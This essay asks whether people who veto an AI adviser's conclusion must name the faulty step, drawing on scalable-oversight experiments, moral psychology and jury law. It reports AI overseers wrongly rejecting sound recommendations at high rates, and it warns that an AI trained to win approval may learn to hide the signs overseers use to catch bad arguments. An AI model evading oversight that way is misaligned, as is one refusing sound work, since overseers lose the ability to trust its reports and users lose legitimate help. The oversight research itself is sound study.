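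The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the AI's answer and its reasoning. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check. For a translation into Lojban, for example, one point was to look up whether "klaku" means "cry".

The list of suggested checks didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the checks were likely to be useful. A group of ten people who never saw the AI's answer also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, though ten is too few to conclude much.

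The most worrying result was that people were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people more confident in its answer.

Someone who treats each successful check as support for the conclusion of a long argument will become far too confident, even if every check is accurate, because nearly every step of a flawed argument may be correct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an argument of 50 steps has exactly one error. If someone checks ten steps at random and finds no error, the chance that the argument is flawed should fall only to 44%.

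The hospital could reduce this problem by having someone study the alarm records before reading the adviser's argument. It might also avoid telling them that an experienced nurse has vetoed the policy. Someone who expects to find a fault may be too quick to find one, though Recchia and colleagues didn't test for bias in that direction.

### AI overseers that reject sound work

AI overseers can err in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues had five AI models review restaurant recommendations. In one case, a customer wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The recommendation was either Le Sel, which met all three requirements, or Chateau West, which was too expensive. The overseer could read customer reviews, including a complaint about an $80 meal.

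The researchers varied only the explanation that accompanied the recommendation. Every overseer judged the recommendations with no explanation and with three increasingly detailed accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked the requirements. The most detailed account included a special check of the requirement that the bad recommendation broke, with a false report that the check had found no problem.

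The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail in the explanation. But they rejected 60% of the good ones when given the most detailed explanation, up from 39% with no explanation. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of rejecting good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models rose by only about ten points.

A rejection is also weaker evidence that a recommendation is bad when the recommendation comes with the most detailed explanation. If half the recommendations are bad, these figures imply that the chance that a rejected one is bad falls from about 72% without an explanation to a little over 62% with the most detailed explanation.

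The overseers gave a reason for every mistaken rejection. In about 60% of cases, they said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. The researchers had deliberately left this information out, and once they added it, the complaint disappeared and mistaken rejections became much less common. About half of those that remained came from overseers treating a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

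So requiring a reason would not have stopped any of these rejections. Many of the reasons named a particular requirement, and someone would have had to check them. The overseer's confidence would have been little help in deciding which to check, at least for the worst overseer, Qwen3-Next-80B. It reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

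### Advisers who must list every conflict

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires even more detail, but from the advisers instead of the judge. Two AI advisers who disagree read each other's reasoning. Each must then list every concrete conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and say which adviser has the stronger argument on each one. Each may then keep its answer or switch to the other's. They repeat this up to five times, and a weaker AI model makes the final decision.

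The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the two advisers had initially disagreed. The results, averaged over several sets of questions and two pairs of advisers, were as follows:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 20% |
| Debate | 49% |
| The judge reads two independent arguments | 57% |
| The advisers list and discuss their conflicts | 62% |
| Always choosing the stronger adviser's answer | 65% |

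Listing conflicts clearly worked better than debate here. But anyone who knew which adviser was stronger would have done slightly better still by trusting that adviser.

One puzzle shows how a list of conflicts can mislead. The task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. One adviser had the correct solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. The other proposed 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. In the first round, each adviser listed two conflicts, decided that the other had won both, and switched to the other's answer. The procedure eventually reached the right answer, but the adviser who started with that answer had given it up after comparing the two arguments point by point.

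The judge's instructions allowed it to override a consensus it didn't trust, but in one set of tests it accepted the advisers' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. If both advisers settled on the same wrong answer, the judge was therefore unlikely to correct it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and say that dishonest ones could defeat both this method and debate.

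### How far AI judges resemble people

Many companies now use AI models as overseers, so these results matter even if people behave differently. They can also suggest what to test on people next. Recchia and colleagues compared their first experiment, which used human judges, with a 2024 experiment that used weak AI models as judges. In both, seeing arguments for each answer helped when the AI under review was wrong but gave no consistent advantage overall. Unlike the human judges, the AI judges also became less accurate when the AI under review was right.

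People and models differ in which mistakes they find difficult. Untrained people agreed almost perfectly about errors that GPT-4 missed half the time, although newer models have closed much of that gap. Chen and colleagues' model overseers became more suspicious when they read a detailed account of the checking, but nobody has shown the same restaurant recommendations to human overseers.

AI judges are least informative about people when objections are tacit. A model that reads five lines about the hospital's policy has nothing like the administrator's twenty years of night shifts. It may fail to explain a judgment for reasons unrelated to experience, so an experiment that treats its unexplained objections like hers could badly overestimate or underestimate the value of hers.

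None of these experiments compared overseers who had to name the faulty step with overseers who could reject an argument without explanation. A hospital could test this by showing its own nurses a mixture of sound policies and policies with known flaws. Half the nurses could reject a policy without explanation, while the other half would have to say which line was wrong. The flaws should include some that nurses learn about only by working at night, since the requirement to name the faulty line is most likely to miss those.

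## Moral dumbfounding: condemning an act without being able to say why

Psychologists have studied unexplained rejections in a different setting, by interviewing people about acts they condemn. Some people run out of reasons and still don't change their minds, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

### Julie, Mark and the devil's advocate

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, decide to have sex once while on holiday in France. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again and feel closer. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated body. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody gets hurt. For comparison, the students also discussed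 Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife.

The interviewer argued against whatever the students said, mainly by replying that the siblings had harmed nobody and that being disgusting doesn't make an act wrong. The siblings had used two forms of contraception, which countered objections about inbreeding, and the story ended happily, which countered worries about the relationship. At the start, 20% of the students thought that what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32% did, so about two-thirds still condemned it. While discussing the siblings, 23 students said at some point that they couldn't explain their view, compared with two while discussing Heinz.

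Some of them were flustered. Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that the act was just wrong.

Haidt concluded that people usually first feel that something is wrong and then look for reasons. A follow-up experiment quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* seems to fit this. Participants who were distracted by another task were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same and they were no easier to persuade.

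McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out a weakness in the comparison with Heinz. Students mostly approved of Heinz and condemned the siblings, so perhaps condemnation is simply harder to defend than approval. McHugh repeated the interviews with 31 people and changed the Heinz story so that they would mostly condemn the druggist who had Heinz arrested. He counted people as dumbfounded if they admitted having no reason, or said "it's just wrong" and could add nothing when asked for more. By this measure, 18 people were dumbfounded about the siblings, 11 about the cannibal and none about Heinz. People also laughed more than twice as often when dumbfounded as when giving reasons.

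### Whether anyone believed the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had a good reason all along, namely that they didn't believe the happy ending. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that no one close to it would suffer bad consequences (20).

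The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. The students could choose reasons from a list or add their own. The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions and said it was a given that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they chose fell from two to 0.3. Most of the 21 looked dumbfounded, since 15 of them chose, before or after the rebuttal, the option of having no strong reason but feeling it was wrong. Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe that the night would have no bad consequences.

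Students even dropped reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. Twelve had said the act was wrong because it could have harmed the siblings emotionally. The lack of actual harm doesn't answer this, just as getting home safely doesn't excuse a drunk driver. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, the students agreed they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

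In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for condemning the siblings' act. To qualify, a student had to believe both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students qualified, and four of them had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

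McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, replied that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the verdict. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat would tick the crowd on a list of possible reasons, even though it wasn't why he decided against swimming.

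They therefore excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it, unprompted, when they first gave their verdict. In their largest study, 502 people read the story and some rebuttals online, then chose between "there is nothing wrong", "it's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "it's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The second option was chosen by 88 people. Only nine of them still counted as dumbfounded under Royzman and colleagues' exclusions, compared with 52 under the new ones.

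| Who counts as dumbfounded about the siblings | Share of everyone in the study |
|---|---|
| McHugh's interviews: gives no reason when pressed | 18 of 31 (58%) |
| McHugh and colleagues online: selects "can't think of a reason" | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| The same, leaving out people who stated a reason and agreed with it | 52 of 502 (10%) |
| The same, leaving out people who only agreed with a reason | 9 of 502 (2%) |
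| Royzman and colleagues: believes no reason applies and still won't budge | 1 of 53 (2%) |

The last two rows are almost identical, so the two sides disagree less about how people behave than about which people to exclude. Royzman and colleagues' test seems too strict. In the large online study, it also excluded 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, on the grounds that they had a reason to condemn it. But the online measure is also flawed, because people who want to finish a survey quickly can select "can't think of a reason" without trying.

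McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people who appealed to harm applied that reason elsewhere, for example by condemning boxing. Almost nobody did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can consistently accept the risk of a broken nose in a regulated sport and object to the risk of wrecking a family.

### What a missing reason is evidence of

If Haidt is right, the administrator who names claim 3 and the administrator who names nothing may have reached their verdicts in the same way, and the first may just be better at finding a reason afterwards. A hospital that counted only the first administrator's veto would be selecting for that skill.

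If Royzman and colleagues are right, most people who seem to have no reason do have one, and the questioning makes them stop mentioning it. An AI adviser could easily do the same to an overseer. Suppose it tells the administrator that the alarms missed nobody last year. She may stop arguing about the alarms because she has no answer, even though she still doesn't believe they are safe. The hospital should ask her what she still believes about each line, rather than assume she has given up any objection she stops making.

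McHugh and colleagues' results suggest that such questions would help many people but not everyone. Some couldn't state a reason even when they were alone at a computer, with nobody arguing with them in person.

None of this research shows whether a verdict without a reason is likely to be correct, because there are no records to check a verdict about Julie and Mark against. The stories also differ from oversight because an author can stipulate that nobody gets hurt, so a reader who doubts it is arguably rejecting the story's premise. An AI adviser can only predict that ending the 2 a.m. round will hurt nobody, and the administrator is free to doubt that prediction.

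The way a question is asked can also make reasons harder to find. Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that the siblings' story describes family and sex so strangely that readers are "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded". Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when they had to justify their judgment of the person instead of the act. The administrator might likewise struggle to fault any of the adviser's five lines, but easily say what is wrong with a hospital where nobody checks on patients at night.

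Culture also seems to affect which stories cause moral dumbfounding. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found it in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. In the Chinese sample, the cannibal story caused the most. In the other two, the story that caused the most was about a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Western participants can usually give reasons for their judgment of that story.

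Finally, someone else may be able to state the reason. McHugh describes the philosopher Andrew Sneddon's comparison with computers. Most people can't say how a computer works, but they are right to think that an engineer could. This supports putting a conclusion on hold while others look for the fault, provided someone has the expertise to find it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. He added that the police had helped witnesses communicate more of what they knew by having them choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. So how much people can express depends partly on the means they're given. An overseer who can't name a faulty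 step may still be able to pick out past cases that this one reminds her of.

The existence of tacit knowledge doesn't show that any particular hunch is an instance of it. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on most points. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

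- The surroundings are regular enough that the cues a person notices really do predict what happens.
- The person has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback on whether earlier judgments were right.

A person's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters can be very confident, but their fields offer too few reliable cues to learn from.

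One of their examples resembles the administrator's case. Nurses in a newborn unit could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers then asked them about particular babies on particular shifts and worked out a list of cues. Some of the cues weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

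A strict rule that objectors must name the faulty step would have excluded those nurses' objections on the first day. The example also shows that some tacit objections can be put into words, although the nurses needed trained interviewers to help them do it.

The administrator meets both conditions for only some of her judgments. When she suspected at night that a patient was getting worse, she usually found out by morning whether she was right. But she has probably never seen how the ward does without the round, and she couldn't have seen how much faster patients would have recovered with more sleep. Her hunch that confused patients will go unnoticed therefore deserves more weight than her hunch that the policy will do harm overall. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often have skill at some of their tasks but not others, and don't notice where their skill ends.

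Novel conclusions from AI systems mostly don't meet these conditions. An overseer who thinks a safety case for a new model looks wrong has seen few such cases. If the model is hiding something, she may not find out for years, or ever. Her experience with earlier models may also mislead her, because the next one can make different mistakes. And if developers train an AI to win approval, it may learn to remove the signs that overseers used to rely on to recognize bad arguments.

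Some reviewers are in a better position. A programmer who thinks a piece of AI-written code looks fragile has usually seen thousands of bugs and found out quickly which suspicions were right. That experience still counts when the code is new, as long as it fails in familiar ways.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to approval too. If nobody has had the chance to learn which safety arguments are good, an overseer's feeling that each step looks fine is no better trained than her feeling that the whole looks wrong, so a developer can't cite those conditions to dismiss her veto and then rely on her approval of the steps.

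### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Asking for a reason can change the judgment itself, though everything so far assumes it doesn't. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). Forty-nine students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from very good to very bad. Some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The ratings of students who didn't write reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For students who wrote reasons, the average was 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

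Wilson and Schooler proposed that people mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to match. Students don't have to share an expert's taste in jam, but a later experiment measured students' satisfaction with their own choices. Wilson and several colleagues let students take home a poster, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

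This suggests a danger for an overseer. The administrator's unease may have nothing to do with staffing, but she might object that the staffing figures look thin, since figures are easy to discuss, and then drop her veto when the adviser produces better ones.

Describing something can also interfere with memory of it. Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who watched a video of a bank robbery and then described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. They called this verbal overshadowing. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2014 report (Alogna and colleagues). When people wrote the description straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, they were only 4 points less likely to identify him than people who wrote none. When they waited 20 minutes before writing it and saw the line-up soon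 afterwards, they were 16 points less likely.

The effect is real but usually smaller than the original result, and it depends on timing. Because the robber was in every line-up, the experiments can't show whether the description damaged people's memory or just made them more reluctant to choose anyone.

Vocabulary may also matter. In a 1996 experiment by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, describing a wine made it harder for regular drinkers without formal training to recognise it later, but didn't affect trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. These regular drinkers had learned to taste differences they had no words for. Someone with twenty years of night shifts and no training in writing risk assessments could be in a similar position.

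None of these participants was looking for a false step in an argument, and that task may depend more on words than tasting jam does. Still, as an easy precaution, the hospital can record the administrator's verdict and confidence before asking her to explain, and keep that record even if she later changes her mind.

### Rejecting arguments because the conclusion is unwelcome

The best evidence for distrusting unexplained rejections comes from research on belief bias. In a 1983 study, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether short arguments were valid. They told participants to assume that the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion had to follow. One valid argument had a conclusion that most people don't believe:

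1. No nutritional things are inexpensive.
2. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
3. Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

An invalid argument went from "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" to "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Across the experiments, people accepted these shares of the arguments:

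| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People wrongly rejected 44% of valid arguments when they didn't believe the conclusion, compared with 11% when they did. An overseer who reacted this way would block many sound but unwelcome conclusions.

However, the same figures show that the bias distorts approvals more than rejections. Suppose half of all arguments are invalid. When people reject an argument, it is invalid 67% of the time if the conclusion is unbelievable and 73% of the time if it is believable. When they accept one, it is valid 85% of the time if the conclusion is unbelievable but only 56% of the time if it is believable. Someone's acceptance of an argument for what they already believed is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is valid. A hospital that demands reasons only from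 people who reject a conclusion does not address this larger problem.

Participants in the experiment also had to assume that the premises were true, which an overseer doesn't have to do. Someone who is sure that vitamin tablets are nutritional can reasonably conclude that one of the premises is false, and the first one is. The experiment counts this as a mistake, but in oversight it is the same reasoning that G. E. Moore used against the sceptic. The experiment does show that people who dislike a conclusion sometimes blame a valid inference.

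### People who lack the words, and people who bear the veto

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there kept groping her and pressing himself against her. She tried to avoid him, became ill from the stress and finally quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to give her reason for leaving. She didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down. Later she met other women who had been through the same thing, and together they named it "sexual harassment".

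Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. It happens when a group has had little say in forming its society's shared ideas, so the society has no concept for an important part of the group's experience and its members can't make that experience understood. Wood had a good objection but couldn't write it in the box. Being cleverer or calmer might not have helped much, because she needed to talk to other women. A hospital could likewise let night staff compare experiences before anyone has to write down an objection. An AI system could also suggest wordings, but preferably not the system whose conclusion is in dispute.

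Even when the concepts exist, some people are better at using them in the approved style. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that prizing calm, rational argument in discussions favours people who already sound calm and rational to others, and who tend to have more education and status. She wanted to make room for testimony, in which people describe their own perspective without having to build an argument. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly criticised norms that favour formal, general and unemotional speech, and argued that storytelling should count too.

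The administrator might be able to tell the story of a man she found at 3 a.m., confused and pulling out his drip, while his monitor showed nothing unusual. A procedure that accepts only the number of a faulty line excludes that story. If the story is allowed, someone can ask how often such nights occur, since one memorable patient may be very unrepresentative. Sanders and Young have no reason to oppose that question.

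But an unexplained veto also has victims, who may be no more powerful or articulate than the person who cast it. In 2001, Haidt and Matthew Hersh interviewed American liberals and conservatives about sexual behaviour, including homosexuality. According to McHugh's summary of the study, conservatives gave more dumbfounded answers on some of the issues. If "I can't explain it, it's just wrong" is enough to block something, it will protect a landlord who turns away a gay couple as well as it would have protected Carmita Wood. The couple can't rebut a reason that nobody has given.

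Wood objected to what someone had done to her, whereas the landlord's objection burdens other people. That difference seems a better place to draw the line than how well either of them speaks. The less an objection burdens others, the less the person making it should have to explain. By this standard, the administrator owes more of an explanation than Wood did. If her veto keeps the round going for three months while the hospital looks for a fault, nurses will wake stable patients on about ninety more nights, and those patients can fairly ask what the hospital is looking for and when it will stop.

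## Juries: verdicts that contradict written answers, and jurors removed without a reason

American courts have faced both halves of the hospital's problem. They have a rule for juries whose answers to separate questions contradict their overall verdict. They also let lawyers reject a juror without explanation, and have spent forty years trying to stop lawyers from using this power to discriminate.

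### When the verdict contradicts the answers

In most American civil trials, the jury gives a general verdict, which says who wins but not why. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Federal Special Verdicts* quotes a comparison of such verdicts to the oracle of Delphi. Part (b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 49* (2010) lets a judge see more of the reasoning by asking the jury for a general verdict and for written answers about particular facts. The judge's options then depend on how well these fit together:

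| The written answers | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| Agree with each other and with the verdict | Enter judgment on both |
| Agree with each other but contradict the verdict | Enter judgment according to the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial |
| Contradict each other, and at least one contradicts the verdict | Send the jury back or order a new trial |

This meta-level rule exists before the trial starts, when nobody knows which side it will help. But the administrator would propose her rule after reading the recommendation she wants to stop.

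Rule 49(b) tends to favor the steps, which are the jury's written answers, over the verdict. In the middle row, the judge may follow the answers and ignore the verdict, but may not do the reverse. The rule doesn't always determine which prevails, though, and a judge who sends the jury back doesn't have to say which answer was wrong.

*Hundley v. District of Columbia*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2007, illustrates the rule. An off-duty police officer, Marcus Gaines, shot and killed Brian Hundley outside an apartment building. Gaines testified that Hundley had put his right hand behind his back and then lunged. A neighbour said Hundley had his hands in the air. The jury cleared Gaines of assault and excessive force, but answered no to a written question about whether Hundley had put his hand behind his back and lunged before the shot.

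Judges must first look for a reasonable reading that reconciles the verdict with the jury's written answer. The defendants suggested that Hundley might have lunged without hiding his hand, or reached into his jacket. The court didn't accept this, because both sides had told the jury to choose between two stories, and the jury had rejected the only one that justified the shot. The trial judge had dismissed the jurors almost immediately, so nobody could ask them what they meant. The court ordered a new trial on those claims without deciding whether the verdict or the answer was wrong.

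### A judge who chose the faulty answer

In the Third Circuit's *McLaughlin v. Fellows Gear Shaper Company* (1986), a machine had cut off a worker's thumb. The jury found that the machine was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen workers standing on the machine. It also found that the worker had "assumed the risk", which under Pennsylvania law meant that he should get nothing, but it awarded him and his wife $120,000.

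The judge asked two more questions, and the jury answered that standing on the machine had not been a substantial cause of the accident. When he asked which side they meant to win, they said the worker. He then deleted the finding about risk, because there was no evidence that the worker had knowingly put his thumb in danger.

Two of the three appeal judges approved. The third, Judge Adams, thought the answers contradicted the verdict but not each other, since a machine can be defective even if its operator accepts the danger. On that view, the trial judge could have followed the answers, asked the jury to reconsider or ordered a new trial, but could not choose which answer to drop. The wording of the rule seems to support Adams, since none of its options lets a judge drop an answer.

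In a contract dispute between two companies, Team and Waypoint, the Fifth Circuit noted that the result might depend on whether the jury had given a general verdict with answers or a special verdict, which consists of answers alone. Everyone knew the rule in advance, but it still led to a dispute about which part of it applied, a small example of how applying one rule can require another.

### What jurors change when a judge sends them back

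Sending jurors back sounds neutral, but it lets them change whichever answer stands in the way of the result they want. In the Third Circuit's *Riley v. K Mart Corporation* (1988), a man had slipped in a shop's cafeteria. Pennsylvania law gave him nothing if he was more than half to blame. The judge told the jurors so after their first answers, and they came back with new ones:

| | First answers | Second answers |
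|---|---|---|
| Customer's share of the blame | 70% | 49.9% |
| Shop's share of the blame | 30% | 50.1% |
| Total damages | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Shop's share of the damages | $75,000 | $75,150 |

The jurors had evidently decided that the shop should pay about $75,000 and adjusted their factual findings to fit. The appeals court ordered a new trial because it had no principled way to choose between the two sets of answers.

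The Ninth Circuit's *Duk v. MGM Grand Hotel, Inc.* (2003) reached the opposite result. A drunk gambler had a heart attack after hotel guards detained him. The jury put 65% of the blame on him, which meant he should get nothing under Nevada law, but also set damages at $3.3 million. The judge told the jurors only that their verdict was inconsistent and that they should keep deliberating. Twenty minutes later they lowered his share of the blame to 49% and left the damages unchanged.

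The appeals court accepted this as a genuine change of mind, partly because the damages had stayed the same. That seems generous, since jurors who wanted him to get the money only had to move his share of the blame below the limit. The test used in these two cases can detect a jury that protects the exact payment, but not one that just wants the injured person to win. The Fourth Circuit was more suspicious in an earlier case and treated sending such a jury back as little different from telling it to find the defendant liable.

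An overseer who approves every step but rejects the conclusion might do the same as these jurors. If someone tells the administrator only that her answers conflict, she can lower her rating of claim 3 until they no longer conflict. Her record will be consistent, but her new rating won't be good evidence about the alarms.

A judge can instead ask jurors to confirm particular answers. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lister v. City of Las Vegas* (2025), a firefighter sued over an incident in which a captain who was feeding steak to a dog called to her as if she were the dog. The jury found the incident severe and offensive, but not motivated by race or gender. It found no violation of the law, yet awarded her $150,000. The judge asked each juror whether they had found no discrimination and no retaliation. All said yes, and the judge cancelled the award.

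The trial judge thought the jurors probably wanted to compensate her for an ugly incident that this law didn't cover. So a person can react sensibly to a whole case and still be answering a different question from the one on the form. The hospital could check for this by asking the administrator whether she objects to the policy because she thinks it will harm patients or for some other reason.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

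Federal civil juries normally have to be unanimous, so a contradiction usually means that the jurors made a mistake or struck a bargain. A panel of judges that decides by majority can contradict itself even though no judge has done either. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The example below comes from List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*:

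| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under premise-based voting, the court votes on the first two questions and works out the third, so the defendant pays. Under conclusion-based voting, it counts only the votes in the last column, so the defendant doesn't pay.

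Majority answers can even contradict a unanimous verdict. List and Pettit also imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim wins by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the purchase.

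When a conclusion requires every premise to be true, a court that votes on the premises accepts the conclusion whenever it would have done so by voting on the conclusion directly, and sometimes when it would not. Suppose each of three judges is right about each of two premises 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both premises are true, the court correctly accepts the conclusion 80% of the time by voting on the premises and 70% by voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, it wrongly accepts the conclusion 9% of the time by voting on the premises and 7% by voting on the conclusion. Voting on the conclusion is more cautious, which may suit a decision to release a dangerous product.

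The choice also depends on what people are voting about. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three friends choosing a restaurant. Two prefer a bistro, one for its food and the other because it is close, and the third prefers a rib restaurant. They should go to the bistro, because nobody has to justify a preference. Judgments can be wrong, so the reasons for them matter more.

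In their 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither voting on the issues nor voting on the outcome is always better, and that judges should discuss the choice and hold a "metavote" whenever the paradox arises. Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, objects that judges may also disagree about how to choose a method. In Nash's example, two of three judges think a trial court should have excluded a confession, and a different two think that such an error would have been serious enough to matter. The court overturns the conviction if the judges vote on the issues, but upholds it if they vote on the outcome. By the time of a metavote, every judge knows which method would overturn the conviction. A rule that the court adopts before the case arises avoids that problem, though it may fit some cases badly.

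### Why no voting rule escapes the paradox

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't special to majority voting. They assume that at least two people each give consistent yes-or-no answers about two claims, about whether both are true, and about whether it is false that both are true. A voting procedure should satisfy three conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual answers.
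- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so that the same pattern of votes always leads to the same result.

No such procedure can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other answers. The contract case shows why for three judges:

1. Since the procedure treats voters and questions alike, only the number of votes for a claim can matter.
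2. "The contract was valid", "the defendant broke it" and "these aren't both true" each have two votes. The court must therefore accept all three or reject all three.
3. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself.
4. If it rejects all three, it has to accept that the first two claims are both true, since it has rejected the denial of this. But then it must accept that the contract was valid, which it has just rejected.

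Every way to avoid these contradictions requires giving something up. Premise-based voting stops treating all questions alike, and it works only if people agree on which claims are the premises. A group can also let one person decide, or hope that members' views line up from left to right. Or it can accept only claims with very large majorities. With *k* separate questions, contradictions disappear if a claim needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. In the contract case, *k* is 3, so a claim would need the votes of all three judges, and the court would not decide any of the questions.

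List and Pettit's theorem doesn't excuse a single overseer whose reasons and conclusions conflict. As Kornhauser and Sager explain, an ideal individual can make her reasons and conclusions consistent even when a group can't. List and Pettit also leave out degrees of confidence, so an overseer with a small doubt about each of 50 steps is in the same position as the author in the preface paradox, not the court.

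The paradox matters when several people share the work of oversight. The court as a whole can't name a premise it rejects, but judges 1 and 2 can each name one. If a hospital let a committee reject a policy only after its members agreed on which line was faulty, the hospital could ignore an objection for which every member had a specific reason. It should ask each member separately which line is faulty. Factored cognition hides the conflict completely when different people approve different steps, because this is premise-based voting with no vote on the conclusion.

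### Removing a juror on a hunch

Before a trial, lawyers can ask the judge to remove a prospective juror "for cause", for example because the juror is the defendant's cousin. They can also use a peremptory challenge, which removes a juror without a stated reason. In an ordinary federal felony trial, the prosecution gets six of these and the defence ten.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone made an early argument for tacit objections when he defended removing jurors without a stated reason. He thought a defendant might dislike a juror "upon the bare looks and gestures", and should not have to face a jury that made him uneasy. Some bad vetoes are also tolerable in a trial, because each side has a limited number and another person takes the empty seat, whereas a hospital that blocks a good policy may have nothing to put in its place.

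A limit on removals doesn't help much against prejudice when few people from a group are in the pool. At the trial of James Batson, a Black man in Kentucky, the prosecutor removed all four Black prospective jurors, and an all-white jury convicted him of burglary. Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision, *Swain v. Alabama*, a defendant could successfully challenge such removals only by showing that prosecutors removed Black jurors in case after case. Few defendants could collect that evidence, since nobody had to explain individual removals.

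In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Court let defendants rely on what happened at their own trial. The procedure has three steps:

1. The defendant points to facts that suggest the prosecutor removed a juror because of race.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
3. The judge decides whether the removal was deliberate discrimination.

Later decisions extended this to defence lawyers, civil trials and discrimination by sex. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, arguing that a challenge that needs a reason is no longer peremptory. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the majority but thought the remedy was too weak. He predicted that any prosecutor could easily think of a neutral reason and that judges would struggle to tell whether it was genuine. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges.

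### Reasons that are easy to supply

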